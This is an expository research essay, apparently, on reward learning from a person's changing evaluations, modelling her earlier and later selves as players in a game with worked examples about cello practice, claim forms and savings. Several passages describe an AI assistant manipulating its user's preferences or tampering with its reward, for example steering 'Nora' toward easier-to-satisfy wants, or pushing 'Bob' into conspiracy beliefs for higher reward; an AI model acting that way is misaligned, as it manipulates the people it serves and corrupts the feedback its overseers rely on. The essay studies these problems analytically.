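# Reward specification when a person's later evaluations can manipulate earlier ones

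## What does it mean for a later evaluation to manipulate an earlier one?

Reward specification is the part of building an AI system in which developers decide what the system should aim for and express that aim as a reward, a number the system learns to maximize. A reward for chess is easy to write, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a draw. Nobody can write such a formula for a helpful answer or a well-planned week, so developers usually have the system learn the aim from people's judgements of what it does. But people change, and someone who uses the same system for months will judge it many times. Each time, they can use their judgement to steer the system and, through it, their own earlier or later selves.

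### Learning an objective from evaluations

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, people give feedback on samples of the system's output, often by picking the better of two answers. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict this feedback, so that it can score outputs no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the original system until its outputs score highly with the reward model. In practice, they repeat these steps many times.

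The reward model needs some bridge from choices to scores. A common one, the Bradley–Terry model, supposes that the person attaches a hidden score $r$ to each answer and prefers A to B with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

If A and the alternative have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is one point higher, its chance rises to 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most likely.

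The formula doesn't include time. It gives a person one set of scores, so if they make the opposite choice a month later, the model attributes the difference to chance. It also doesn't allow for someone who chooses an answer because of what choosing it will bring about. Casper and colleagues state the main assumption of their formal account explicitly, which is that a human's desires fit a single reward function, and they add that this fails to reflect reality in several ways.

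The simplification does little harm for a task like checking a summary against its source, but it matters more for an assistant that someone uses for years. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to her choices from both periods, and half favour salad and half burgers, the model will give the two foods equal scores. The assistant will then treat Alice as indifferent between them, although she had a preference in each period.

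The assumption persists in personalised products. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds it both where developers target a fixed set of values and where personal assistants target whatever preferences they currently infer from the user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people hold several layers of preference at once, and that combining these into one objective favours whichever signals are easiest to observe.

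### One year, rated twice

Suppose Nora has an assistant that plans her free time. It tries out a schedule in January, she rates it at the end of the month, and the assistant then sets the schedule for the rest of the year. At the end of December, she rates the whole year. In January she has just bought a cello and wants ten hours of practice a week. By December she thinks two would have been plenty and would rather have spent the rest of the time with her friends.

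Each of these two Noras is a *self*, meaning the person at one time, treated as a separate evaluator. An *evaluation* is a rating, comparison or reward that a self gives the assistant. The *reward rule* turns the selves' evaluations into the reward that the assistant maximises. In this example, each self names the number of weekly hours it considers best, and the assistant loses points equal to the sum of the squared distances between its plan and the two figures. The assistant therefore does best by planning the midpoint, so honest answers of ten and two produce a plan of six hours.

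The assistant has to settle the plan long before December, so it predicts the December figure from how Nora has rated earlier years. A later evaluation can affect an earlier one through this prediction. From the first of January, the assistant works for the reward it expects in December, and what it does in the meantime affects Nora as she is in January.

The assistant has a reason to change what January Nora wants. With figures of ten and two, it loses 32 points even under the best plan (four squared, twice). If January Nora could be content with seven hours, it would lose only 12.5. So a capable assistant might give the good evenings to dinners with friends and leave practice for the end of long days. When Nora asks how adult beginners get on, it might start with the ones who quit. By the time she rates the month on 31 January, she has seen different things than she otherwise would have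 and believes something different about how much she enjoys the cello, and she asks for seven hours.

So far both selves have answered honestly. Now suppose January Nora works out the reward rule. If the assistant expects December Nora to say two, January Nora can get exactly the ten hours a week she wants by asking for eighteen, even though she would hate to practise that much. Eighteen is her *best response*, the choice that serves a player best given what the others do.

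December Nora can do the same. Her rating comes too late to change the year just gone, but the assistant will use it to predict next December's rating, and she knows that her New Year enthusiasm comes back every year. If she says zero when her honest answer is two, next year's plan drops by an hour, whatever next January's Nora asks for. Her false rating also gives the assistant a stronger reason to change next January's Nora's mind, because talking her down from ten hours to seven now saves it 25.5 points instead of 19.5.

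### Correction, manipulation by the AI, and strategic evaluation

Suppose the assistant's records show only that Nora asked for ten hours one January and six the next. Several very different histories could have produced those two numbers.

She may simply have found that ten hours a week hurt her wrist, thought about it, and told the assistant. That is correction, which is what feedback is for. But a changed answer isn't always a correction, because people also change their answers for no good reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions. On average, people changed their answer to an identical question between 6% and 20% of the time. Some participants seemed to be settling into a simpler way of deciding, while others' choices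 looked closer to random. The researchers could tell little from the choices alone about why a person had changed.

Or the assistant may have caused the change because a less ambitious Nora is easier to please. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from correction by what initiated the change. A system normally changes the world to match its objective, but a system that tampers changes the objective to match the world. In one of their toy examples, a robot can learn what to collect from an expert, who answers truthfully, or from a fool, who is happy with anything. The robot usually gets more reward by asking the fool and then collecting everything in sight. An assistant does something similar if it always asks for Nora's rating just after a good dinner, when she is easier to please, although it is choosing when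 to ask one person rather than which person to ask.

Tampering can also mean creating a new evaluator instead of choosing between existing ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can push a man named Bob into becoming a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would score the first push at minus 100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores every further push at plus 100. If the system maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each moment, and has more than two steps left, its best policy is to push every time.

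The remaining case is strategic evaluation, in which one of the user's selves distorts the evaluation. Nora misreports her opinion of the cello because of what the report will make the assistant do and how that will affect her at another date. Her opinion has not changed, and the assistant has done nothing improper to get the rating. This case fits awkwardly into Everitt and Hutter's scheme. The change comes from the user through the proper channel, so it looks like a correction, which a well-behaved assistant should accept. But the report is false, and it harms another self of the same user.

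In practice the cases can overlap. When December Nora exaggerates and the assistant responds by discouraging January Nora, one self manipulates another through the AI's manipulation of its evaluator. The cases still need different remedies. A developer who stopped the assistant from influencing Nora at all would prevent manipulation by this means, and January Nora could go on asking for eighteen hours.

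### Three conditions

A person's earlier and later selves can evaluate strategically against each other only if they want different things, each can foresee how the AI will respond, and each can influence the other.

If the selves agreed, neither would gain by misleading an assistant that served them both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the matching result for one person in an assistance game, a model in which the AI's whole task is to maximise the human's preferences: the human has no incentive to lie to it. (The same work notes that human and AI may still decide differently if they hold different beliefs.)

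People may shade their ratings even when there is no conflict. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) study a recommendation system whose objective matches its users' preferences. The system has only a short early period in which to learn those preferences, so people with minority tastes exaggerate them to be recognised. One TikTok user in their survey described pressing "like" on animal and comedy videos, even ones they did not enjoy, to get away from darker material for a while. This is closer to teaching the system than to a conflict between selves, and a system that understood its users better would make it unnecessary. Better understanding would not resolve a conflict between a self that wants ten hours and one that wants two.

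There is decent evidence that people have some foresight. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) distinguish a naive user, who reacts to each song according to how much they enjoy it now, from a strategic one, who chooses reactions with later songs in mind. They gave 750 people a custom music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. In the survey afterwards, some people reported keeping separate accounts for different moods, which keeps the evaluations they make in one mood from affecting the recommendations they get in another.

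*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user with an impulsive part, which determines how long she keeps watching, and a rational part, which decides only whether to start. The rational part can train the algorithm to serve her real interests, but only if it plans beyond some critical horizon. Otherwise, she ends up serving the algorithm's objective. Nora would have to plan eleven months ahead, much further than a listener deciding whether to skip a song, so I would not assume from the music experiment that she can.

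Earlier evaluations influence later ones in an ordinary way, since the plan Nora approves in January partly shapes who she is in December. If influence ran only in that direction, the problem would be the familiar one of self-control, in which a person binds her later self, who may resent it but cannot influence the earlier one. A later evaluation can influence an earlier one only if the AI acts on expected later evaluations, or if someone can revise the reward for an earlier action afterwards (a retroactive reward). If the assistant maximised only January's rating, Nora in December would have no influence over January. Whether influence runs from later to earlier therefore depends less on Nora than on the people who design the reward rule.

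### A problem in several literatures

No published work seems to set out the whole problem, but Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (2026) comes closest. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person's present and future selves play a strategic game against one another, and argues that an AI agent joins this game as the ally of whichever self is giving it instructions. In Schrage's example, a finance chief clears seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight, and the tired self who wants an empty queue overrules the self who set the quarter's priorities. But Schrage states that he borrows game theory's vocabulary without its mathematics, and he offers no model of an agent that learns from rewards.

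Existing work covers only parts of the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues model an evaluator who changes, and whom the AI can change, but they take each self's reward function as given, so no self chooses what to report. The closest work on reports that people do choose is *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). It proves that a single dishonest evaluator can, in the worst case, almost completely ruin the result of an existing training method. It also proves that any method under which honesty is always each evaluator's best policy must, in the worst case, do at least $k$ times worse than the best achievable result, where $k$ is the number of evaluators. Shirali models a divided person, but the two parts exist at the same moment, and Cen and colleagues set aside conflicts within a person in a footnote.

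An account of the problem therefore has to combine work on games between selves, on dishonest evaluators and on AI systems that influence their own feedback, and the parts do not fit perfectly. If the theorem about $k$ evaluators applied directly to Nora, no rule that made honesty safe for both of her selves could guarantee more than half of the achievable total. But the evaluators in that theorem are separate people with settled tastes who judge a fixed set of examples, whereas January Nora's rating helps determine what December Nora will want.

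## How can one person's successive selves be modelled as players in a game?

Economists began modelling one person as several players in the 1950s, to explain why people make plans and then abandon them. The selves in their models act directly, by spending, saving or putting something off, whereas Nora's selves give evaluations and let an assistant act. The economists' explanation of why selves disagree still applies to her, as a small example shows.

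### One task, three evaluators

Suppose Nora can fill in a claim form on day 1 and receive a refund on day 2. Filling in the form causes her 6 units of annoyance, and the refund gives her 8 units of pleasure. Each of her selves gives full weight to its own day, half weight to all later days and no weight to earlier days.

On day 0 both the form and the refund are in the future, so she halves both and values the task at $-3+4=+1$. On day 1 the annoyance of the form is immediate, so she halves only the refund and values the task at $-6+4=-2$. On day 2 the form is done, and she values the task at $+8$.

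Now suppose the assistant decides whether to put the form in her calendar, and she does whatever is on the calendar. The assistant's reward could be one self's honest evaluation or the sum of all three.

| Evaluation the assistant maximises | Value of the task | Does Nora fill in the form? | Highest cost at which she still would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | +1 | Yes | just under 8 |
| Day 1 | −2 | No | just under 4 |
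| Day 2 | +8 | Yes | no limit |
| Sum of all three | +7 | Yes | just under 10⅔ |

Day-2 Nora would approve of the form even if the annoyance of filling it in had been 600, because she no longer feels any of it. (If she counted the remembered annoyance in full, she would value the task at +2 and would accept an annoyance of at most 8.) An assistant that maximises the sum of her evaluations has a milder version of the same fault. An annoyance of 10 would outweigh the refund, but Nora's evaluations would be −1, −6 and +8, which sum to +1, so the assistant would still have her fill in the form.

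All three selves correctly expect the same annoyance and the same refund. They differ only in how much weight they give to each.

### Three ways to plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced this kind of disagreement to the way people discount the future. In his model, a person at time $\tau$ values a plan of consumption $C$ at

$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

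where $u$ is the pleasure she gets at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far away $t$ is. Strotz's own example is champagne next 26 September. If he looks forward to it because that is his birthday, the weight he gives it stays the same as the day approaches. If the weight depends on distance, it will probably rise.

A person can give more distant days less weight and still stick to her plan whenever she reconsiders it, but Strotz showed that this requires $\lambda(t)=k^t$, so that each further day multiplies the weight by the same factor. He called this the harmony case. Nora's weights don't fit it, because on day 0 she gives days 1 and 2 equal weight and on day 1 she gives day 2 half the weight of day 1. If she instead halved the weight for every day of distance, she would be more impatient but would not change her mind, because she would value the form at −1 on day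 0 and −2 on day 1.

A person outside the harmony case can do one of three things. Strotz's "spendthrift", whom later economists call naive, does not notice the problem. A naive Nora intends on day 0 to fill in the form, then doesn't do it on day 1. Someone who does notice may commit herself. If Nora arranges on day 0 to lose more than 2 units on day 1 unless she fills in the form, she will fill it in, and she would give as much as 1 unit on day 0 for the arrangement. If she can't bind herself, she can plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Her only such plan is to leave the form undone and not count on the refund.

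An assistant could put Nora in any of these positions. If it obeys whichever self spoke last, it reproduces the naive planner's behaviour. If it keeps to her day-0 evaluation whatever she says later, it acts as a commitment device. If it predicts that day-1 Nora will refuse and plans around the refusal, it plans for her as the consistent planner would.

The consistent planner does not always do best. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, doubt that anyone can rank the three planners, because there is no common standard for comparing them, and they cite a result by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin in which foresight makes a person worse off in the long run. For example, suppose a ripening cheese is worth 4 units if Nora eats it on day 1, 7 on day 2, 12 on day 3 and 20 on day 4, and she still counts anything later than today at half its value. Naive Nora plans to wait until day 4, but gives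 in on day 3 and gets 12. Consistent Nora reasons backwards. She knows she would give in on day 3, so on day 2 waiting would be worth only 6, and she would eat the cheese then for 7. On day 1, waiting is therefore worth 3.5 and eating is worth 4, so she eats it at once and gets 4.

Strotz also wondered why people don't commit themselves more often. His answer was that they do not know what they will want or what will be on offer, so they will give something up to keep their options open. Nora has the same reason not to lock her assistant to whatever she said in January.

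### Equilibrium between selves

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared this individual to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest decides how to divide the income from an estate, knowing that he will die that year and the next brother will take over. Later economists turned the comparison into an explicit game.

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied successive generations, each of which cares about its descendants but cares more about itself. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), borrowed their formula for the selves of a single person. At time $t$, she values her consumption from then on at

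$$U_t=u(c_t)+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\delta^k u(c_{t+k}).$$

The ordinary discount factor $\delta$ compounds each period, while $\beta$ applies once to everything in the future. In Nora's rule for the claim form, $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=1$.

In Laibson's model, a life of $T$ periods is an *intrapersonal game*, whose $T$ players are the person's successive selves, one for each period. Each self's strategy is a plan for what it would do after every possible history. In an equilibrium, no self can gain by changing its strategy alone. Laibson requires this to hold after every history, including ones that never occur, a condition economists call subgame perfection. This excludes threats that a later self would lose by carrying out.

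Laibson's consumer can put money into an asset that takes one period to sell, so no self can spend it immediately. Laibson argues that financial innovation may leave people worse off by removing such delays, and an assistant that carries out every instruction at once would remove more of them. The model excludes contracts that force a later self to save, partly because the later self could renegotiate them and partly because American courts generally refuse to enforce the penalties. Day-0 Nora has the same difficulty binding day-1 Nora if day-1 Nora can change the assistant's settings.

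Strotz had told people to choose the best plan they would actually follow. Peleg and Yaari found in 1973 that such a plan may not exist, which is a reason to look for an equilibrium among the selves instead. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give a version of Peleg and Yaari's example with four selves, each of whom gives half weight to everything after her own period.

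- Self 1 chooses a number $\gamma$ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes $1-\gamma$.
- Self 2 can be cautious, consuming 0.4 and guaranteeing 1 each to selves 3 and 4. Or she can consume 1 and leave the rest to self 3.
- Self 3, if self 2 was not cautious, either consumes $\gamma$ and leaves nothing, or consumes nothing and leaves 1 for self 4.

Self 3 will take $\gamma$ if it is above 0.5 and wait if it is below. If self 2 expects her to wait, consuming 1 is worth 1.5 to self 2 and caution only 1.4, so self 2 consumes. If self 2 expects her to take $\gamma$, consuming is worth at most 1.4, and self 2 is cautious. Self 1 prefers caution because it gives her $2.2-\gamma$ instead of $2-\gamma$, so she would like $\gamma$ to be as small as possible while still above 0.5. But there is no smallest number above 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 self 3 is indifferent. Consistent planning settles the tie as self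 2 would like, so self 3 waits, self 2 is not cautious, and self 1's value drops from almost 1.7 to 1.5.

Peleg and Yaari solved this by treating each self as a separate player and looking for an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires only that self 3 choose one of her best options, so when she is indifferent, she can take the 0.5. Self 2 is then cautious, self 1 chooses exactly 0.5, and no self gains by changing her choice. Gul and Pesendorfer explain that, in general, a self's behaviour may have to depend on which options she faced earlier as well as on what she consumed, and that it can jump when the situation changes only slightly. The difficulty disappears if choices come in steps. If $\gamma$ is in hundredths, for example, self 1 picks 0.51. People usually rate an AI on a scale with a few points, so this failure matters more for the theory than for Nora.

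When selves follow one another at intervals, the definition of an *intrapersonal equilibrium* is short. Let $J(t,x;\cdot)$ be the value of a strategy to the self at time $t$ in situation $x$. As He and Zhou state it, a strategy $\hat u$ is an equilibrium if, at every $t$ and $x$,

$$\hat u(t,x)\in\arg\max_u J(t,x;\,u\text{ now},\ \hat u\text{ afterwards}).$$

In continuous time, with one player for every instant, this definition breaks down. A choice that lasts for a single instant has no effect, so every strategy would pass the test. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, follow earlier work in letting each self control a short period of length $h$. Write $u_h$ for the strategy that follows some alternative during that period and then returns to $\hat u$. The strategy $\hat u$ is an equilibrium if, for every alternative, time and situation,

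$$\liminf_{h\to 0}\frac{J(t,x,\hat u)-J(t,x,u_h)}{h}\ \ge\ 0.$$

As the period shrinks, the difference in the numerator usually goes to zero whether or not the alternative is an improvement. Dividing by $h$ gives the rate at which the self would gain or lose, which need not vanish. Björk and colleagues note that $\hat u$ may not be a maximum if the limit is exactly zero, and that there may be several equilibria. They use equilibrium instead of optimality because the best strategy depends on when one judges it.

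An equilibrium is also a *fixed point*, something that a procedure leaves unchanged. *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game* (Huang and Zhou, 2021) applies this idea to decisions about when to stop. Its procedure takes a policy, determines whether each self would rather stop or continue if all later selves followed it, and combines these choices into a new policy. In the example of Nora's cheese, suppose the first policy is "eat it only on day 4". Day-3 Nora would rather eat, so the policy becomes "eat it on day 3 or 4". Under that policy, day-2 Nora would rather eat, and in the next round so would day-1 Nora. After three rounds the policy is "eat it whenever you have it", and further rounds don't change it.

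Huang and Zhou also study two players who each have successive selves, as two people sharing an assistant would. Each person's selves must agree on a policy that also responds to the other person's policy. They prove that such an arrangement exists under certain conditions, and give an example where one of those conditions fails and no such arrangement exists.

A single self could also explain the behaviour that led economists to posit several. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that someone who ties up her savings may have the same preferences throughout but find that temptation takes effort to resist. On that reading, Nora always prefers filling in the form with no way out to skipping it, and prefers skipping it to filling it in while free to skip it. Binding her then makes her better off by the preferences she holds every day, and the assistant has one objective to learn. If there are several selves,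 binding her helps day-0 Nora and harms day-1 Nora. Her choices on days 0 and 1 fit both accounts equally well, so an assistant that learned only from those choices could not tell which was right.

### A game of evaluations

To describe Nora and her assistant, the economists' game needs one change: the selves no longer act. Number them from 1 to $T$. Self $t$ has an evaluation strategy $\sigma_t$, which determines the evaluation she gives after whatever she has seen, and $\sigma$ stands for the whole list of strategies. The reward rule yields a reward $R$, and the assistant adopts the policy with the highest expected reward:

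$$\pi^*(\sigma)\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R\mid\pi,\sigma].$$

Each self has a payoff $U_t$, which is how good she really thinks the assistant's policy is, whatever she reports. Her best responses to the other selves' strategies, written $\sigma_{-t}$, are

$$B_t(\sigma)=\arg\max_{\sigma'_t}\ U_t\big(\pi^*(\sigma'_t,\sigma_{-t})\big).$$

Combining the best responses of all the selves gives the best-response map $B$. An equilibrium is a fixed point of $B$, meaning a list of strategies $\sigma$ with $\sigma\in B(\sigma)$. The assistant is part of the rules of this game, and its only objective is reward. The payoffs are fixed here, but they can vary with the AI's policy in models where the AI changes what people want.

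Nora's cello schedule, set at the midpoint of her January figure $a$ and her December figure $b$, can be modelled as a game between two selves who return every year with the same tastes. January Nora wants ten hours, so her best response is $a=20-b$. December Nora wants two, so hers is $b=4-a$. If the selves can name any number, the game has no equilibrium, because the two figures would have to add up to both 20 and 4.

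But nobody can practise for a negative number of hours. If the assistant accepts no figure below zero, then in the only equilibrium December Nora says 0, January Nora says 20, and the assistant plans ten hours. January Nora gets everything she wants because she can raise her figure far enough to offset December Nora's, which can't go below 0. If the form also had a maximum of 14, January Nora would say 14, December Nora would still say 0, and the plan would be seven hours. A developer who chose the form's range for convenience would therefore unknowingly settle the dispute between the two Noras.

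The last self in Laibson's game spends her own money and has a clear best choice, but the last self in a game of evaluations rates things that have already happened. If there is no next year, December Nora's figure changes nothing for her, so an honest 2 and a spiteful 0 are equally good responses. Laibson's stricter kind of equilibrium does not exclude the 0, since she loses nothing by giving it. But the assistant predicts in January what figure she will give, and it will plan differently depending on whether it expects the 2 or the 0. The model therefore has to include some reason for the last self to prefer one report to another, such as a following year, a settled habit or a dislike of lying.

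### When person and machine share a payoff

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches what a person does and infers what they want. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known model that avoids conflict by giving the person and the machine the same payoff. It is the basic form of the assistance games mentioned earlier. At the start only the person knows the shared goal, and the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

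The human therefore has a reason to teach. Nora might turn down a tolerable evening slot to show that she prefers mornings, even though accepting would be better for her that day. Hadfield-Menell calls the outcome a pedagogical equilibrium when the person teaches well and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching, and finds that it can be much more efficient than having the robot imitate. Its weakness appears in a related model in which the human is still learning what is best. There, the human can use actions purely as signals, which lets the pair learn as well as possible. But if the robot decodes the signals by a different scheme from the one the human used, the pair can do arbitrarily badly, even though they share a goal.

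A different worry came up in an online discussion of a related design, in which an evaluator watches the agent and enters rewards. The agent treats the rewards as evidence of what the evaluator values, rather than as something to maximise, and does what it believes will best achieve those values. In one toy example, states are numbered from 0 to 10, and the evaluator is equally likely to like high numbers or low ones. An agent that always does the same thing has an expected total of 0, while an agent that first moves to 5, sees whether the reward is positive and then goes to 10 or 0 accordingly has an expected total of 5.

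The worry was that the agent acts on its own beliefs about the world, which may differ from the evaluator's. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that the trains are on strike and her assistant thinks it is 10%. A train journey is worth 10 to her if the trains are running and nothing if they aren't, and walking is worth 6. If she reports these values honestly, the assistant expects 9 from the train and sends her to the station, although she expects only 3 from it. If she says she values the train at 5, the assistant expects 4.5 and lets her walk. So an evaluator can gain, by her own estimate, from misreporting what she values.

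A defender of the design accepted this but thought it mattered little, because people would be wise to report honestly rather than assume they know something the AI doesn't. That advice is reasonable about trains, since the lie leaves Nora 3 units worse off if the assistant's estimate is right.

The defender also doubted that a general cooperative game of this kind always has a pair of policies that are each optimal given the other. That doubt is mistaken if the two players have the same payoff and beliefs. Let $V(h,r)$ be the payoff they both expect when the human follows policy $h$ and the robot follows policy $r$, and let $(h^*,r^*)$ be a pair that maximizes $V$. If the human could do better by switching alone to some $h'$, then $V(h',r^*)$ would be larger than the maximum, $V(h^*,r^*)$, which is impossible. The same is true for the robot, so the pair is an equilibrium. This proof requires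 a maximizing pair to exist, as one always does when each player has finitely many policies.

The argument fails when the players maximise different functions, and different beliefs are enough to cause this. In the train example, Nora and the assistant agree on what a journey is worth but rank the options differently because their beliefs differ. An equilibrium may well still exist, but it may not be useful. For example, if the assistant ignores everything Nora says, she has no reason to say one thing rather than another, and if what she says is arbitrary, the assistant is right to ignore it.

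Different goals have the same effect, and advice to defer to the AI's knowledge doesn't help with them. Suppose the assistant maximises the sum of Nora's evaluations of the claim form, and her day-0 and day-2 selves report honestly. On day 1 she can avoid filling it in by reporting −10 instead of −2. She doesn't think the assistant is wrong about the 6 or the 8, so trusting its knowledge gives her no reason to be honest.

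## When do the selves' evaluations settle, and when do they not?

In an equilibrium, no self would gain by being the only one to change her evaluation, but Nora's selves may never reach one. Two small games about her money show what can happen instead. In both, April Nora likes to spend, October Nora likes to save, and each comes back every year with the same tastes.

### A game that goes in circles

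Suppose the assistant has €100 of Nora's money each month to spend or save. Every April and October it asks her to name either concerts or restaurants, and it keeps her latest April and October answers. Each month it spends the money on the treat she named if the two answers match, and saves it otherwise. April Nora wants to spend the money and doesn't mind on which treat, while October Nora wants to save it.

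Say both answers on file are "concerts", so the assistant is buying concert tickets.

1. In October, Nora switches to "restaurants". The answers now differ, and the assistant saves.
2. In April, she switches to "restaurants" too, and the assistant pays for dinners.
3. The next October, she goes back to "concerts", and the assistant saves.
4. The next April, she goes back to "concerts" as well, and the assistant buys tickets again.

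After two years the selves are back to their original answers, with the same reasons to change them again. There are only four possible pairs of answers, and in each pair one self wishes she had given the other answer, so none is an equilibrium.

There is an equilibrium if the selves can randomise. If October Nora tosses a fair coin, April Nora has a 50% chance of a match whatever she says, so she loses nothing by tossing a coin too. The same is true the other way round. The assistant then spends the money half the time. Game theorists call an equilibrium *mixed* if it involves randomising and *pure* if it doesn't. This mixed equilibrium is the only one. If October Nora leaned even slightly towards "concerts", April Nora would always say "concerts", and October Nora would regret leaning.

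Whether the selves cycle or toss coins, about half their answers will be "concerts" in the long run. As with Alice's salads and burgers, a Bradley–Terry model would give the two treats equal scores. This time the equal scores are correct, since neither self cares which treat it is, but they don't reflect the selves' disagreement about whether to spend at all. If the form also offered "neither", October Nora would choose it every time and the assistant would always save.

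This game is called Matching Pennies. In its mixed equilibrium, each player chooses as if by tossing a coin, and whether players who learn from experience end up there depends on how they learn. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) compares several learning rules. In *fictitious play*, each player responds to the whole record of the other's past choices, and the players approach the equilibrium. In *replicator dynamics*, a choice becomes more common the better it has been doing, and the players circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. A long memory helps players approach the equilibrium in fictitious play, because each new result then changes the record less. It hinders them in replicator dynamics, where old results accumulate without reducing the weight of new ones, and players who forget old results faster do reach the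 equilibrium.

Even a perfect memory is sometimes not enough. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a game of three choices per player. Nora's version of the game adds "cinema" to the form. April Nora gets her way if the answers match, October Nora gets hers if she names the next treat on the list after April's (with concerts following cinema), and otherwise neither does. Best responses take the selves through a cycle of six pairs of answers. In fictitious play they also cycle, but they stay at each pair longer than at the one before, so the overall shares never settle. The game does have an equilibrium, in which each self names each treat a third of the time.

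### A game that runs to extremes

Now suppose the assistant decides how much Nora saves each month. Each self reports a target in hundreds of euros, and the assistant saves the average. April Nora's true ideal is 4, October Nora's is 6, and each self's loss is the squared distance between her ideal and the amount saved. Each can report any number, and a negative number is a request to withdraw money.

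Let $x$ be April Nora's report and $y$ October Nora's. April Nora wants their average to be 4, so her best response is $x=8-y$. October Nora wants it to be 6, so hers is $y=12-x$. If both start out honest and April Nora revises first, she reports 2 and the assistant saves €400. October Nora answers with 10, and it saves €600. April Nora then reports −2, and October Nora 14. From then on, April Nora's report falls by 4 every year and October Nora's rises by 4, while the actual saving alternates between €400 and €600.

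Like the cello game without limits, this game has no equilibrium. Randomising doesn't help, because with squared losses each self always has a single best response, which depends only on the average of what the other might report.

Limits on the form stop the escalation, as they did for the cello. If the form accepts only numbers from 0 to 10, the reports end up at 0 and 10, and the assistant saves 5.

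A cost of lying also stops it. Suppose the form again accepts any number, but each self loses a further quarter of her squared misreport, perhaps because she dislikes lying. April Nora's loss is then

$$\left(\frac{x+y}{2}-4\right)^2+\frac14(x-4)^2.$$

It is smallest at $x=6-\tfrac{y}{2}$, and the same calculation for October Nora gives $y=9-\tfrac{x}{2}$. Starting from honest reports, the selves now take turns reporting 3, 7.5, 2.25, 7.875 and so on, with $x$ approaching 2 and $y$ approaching 8. The average is again 5.

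The assistant would also save 5 if both selves were honest, so a developer who looked only at the amount saved would notice nothing wrong. A developer who believed the reports would think the selves' ideals differed by six or ten, when they differ by two.

The lies don't always cancel out. When reports are limited to between 0 and 10, they cancel only because the middle of that range is also halfway between the two ideals. When the selves instead find lying unpleasant, the result is 5 because they dislike it equally. If April Nora disliked it four times as much, the reports would settle at 3⅓ and 7⅓ and the assistant would save 5⅓, so her greater reluctance to lie would move the result further from her ideal.

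### Why the cost of lying makes the reports settle

If two runs of the savings game start with October's reports 1 apart and there is no penalty for lying, April's responses also differ by 1, as do October's replies, so the gap never shrinks. With the penalty, April's responses differ by a half and October's replies by a quarter, and after five rounds the gap is below a thousandth. The reports therefore converge to the same values from every starting point. These values are the only equilibrium, because two runs that started at different equilibria would stay the same distance apart.

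A rule that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor is called a *contraction*. With two selves, best-response dynamics converge if the product of the sizes of their best responses' slopes stays below some fixed number less than 1, whatever the selves report. Each slope measures how far one report moves when the other moves by 1. Without a cost, both slopes are −1 and the product is 1, so the condition fails. With the cost, both are −½ and the product is ¼, so the condition holds. A limit on the form works by flattening the response at the edge, where April Nora reports 0 whether she would have liked to say −2 or −6.

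If each self loses $c$ times her squared misreport, the slope is $-1/(1+4c)$, so any positive $c$ stops the escalation, though a small $c$ stops it only after the misreports have grown large. The selves settle when each misreports by $1/(2c)$ and loses $1/(4c)$. With $c=\tfrac14$, they misreport by 2 and lose 1 each. With $c=\tfrac1{100}$, they report −46 and 56 and lose 25 each, and the assistant still saves 5. A small penalty for exaggeration would therefore leave both selves worse off than a large one.

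Another property that helps is a *potential*, a single function that rises whenever any player gains by changing her choice. The savings game without a cost has one:

$$P(x,y)=4x+6y-\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}.$$

Honest reports give $P=27$. As the selves take turns revising their reports, $P$ rises to 28, 32, 36 and 40, each time by exactly the amount the revising self gains. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that a game with a potential can't cycle, because the potential would have to rise at every step and yet end where it began. The game about concerts and restaurants does cycle, so it has no potential.

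A potential does not by itself prevent escalation. If the form accepts any number, $P$ has no highest value and the selves keep escalating forever. If it accepts only numbers from 0 to 10, $P$ reaches its highest value, 35, when the reports are 0 and 10, and the selves stop there. When each player has only finitely many choices, the players must eventually stop. Heinrich and colleagues note that the order of moves then makes almost no difference to whether they stop, provided everyone who could still gain gets a turn.

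### What a last self changes

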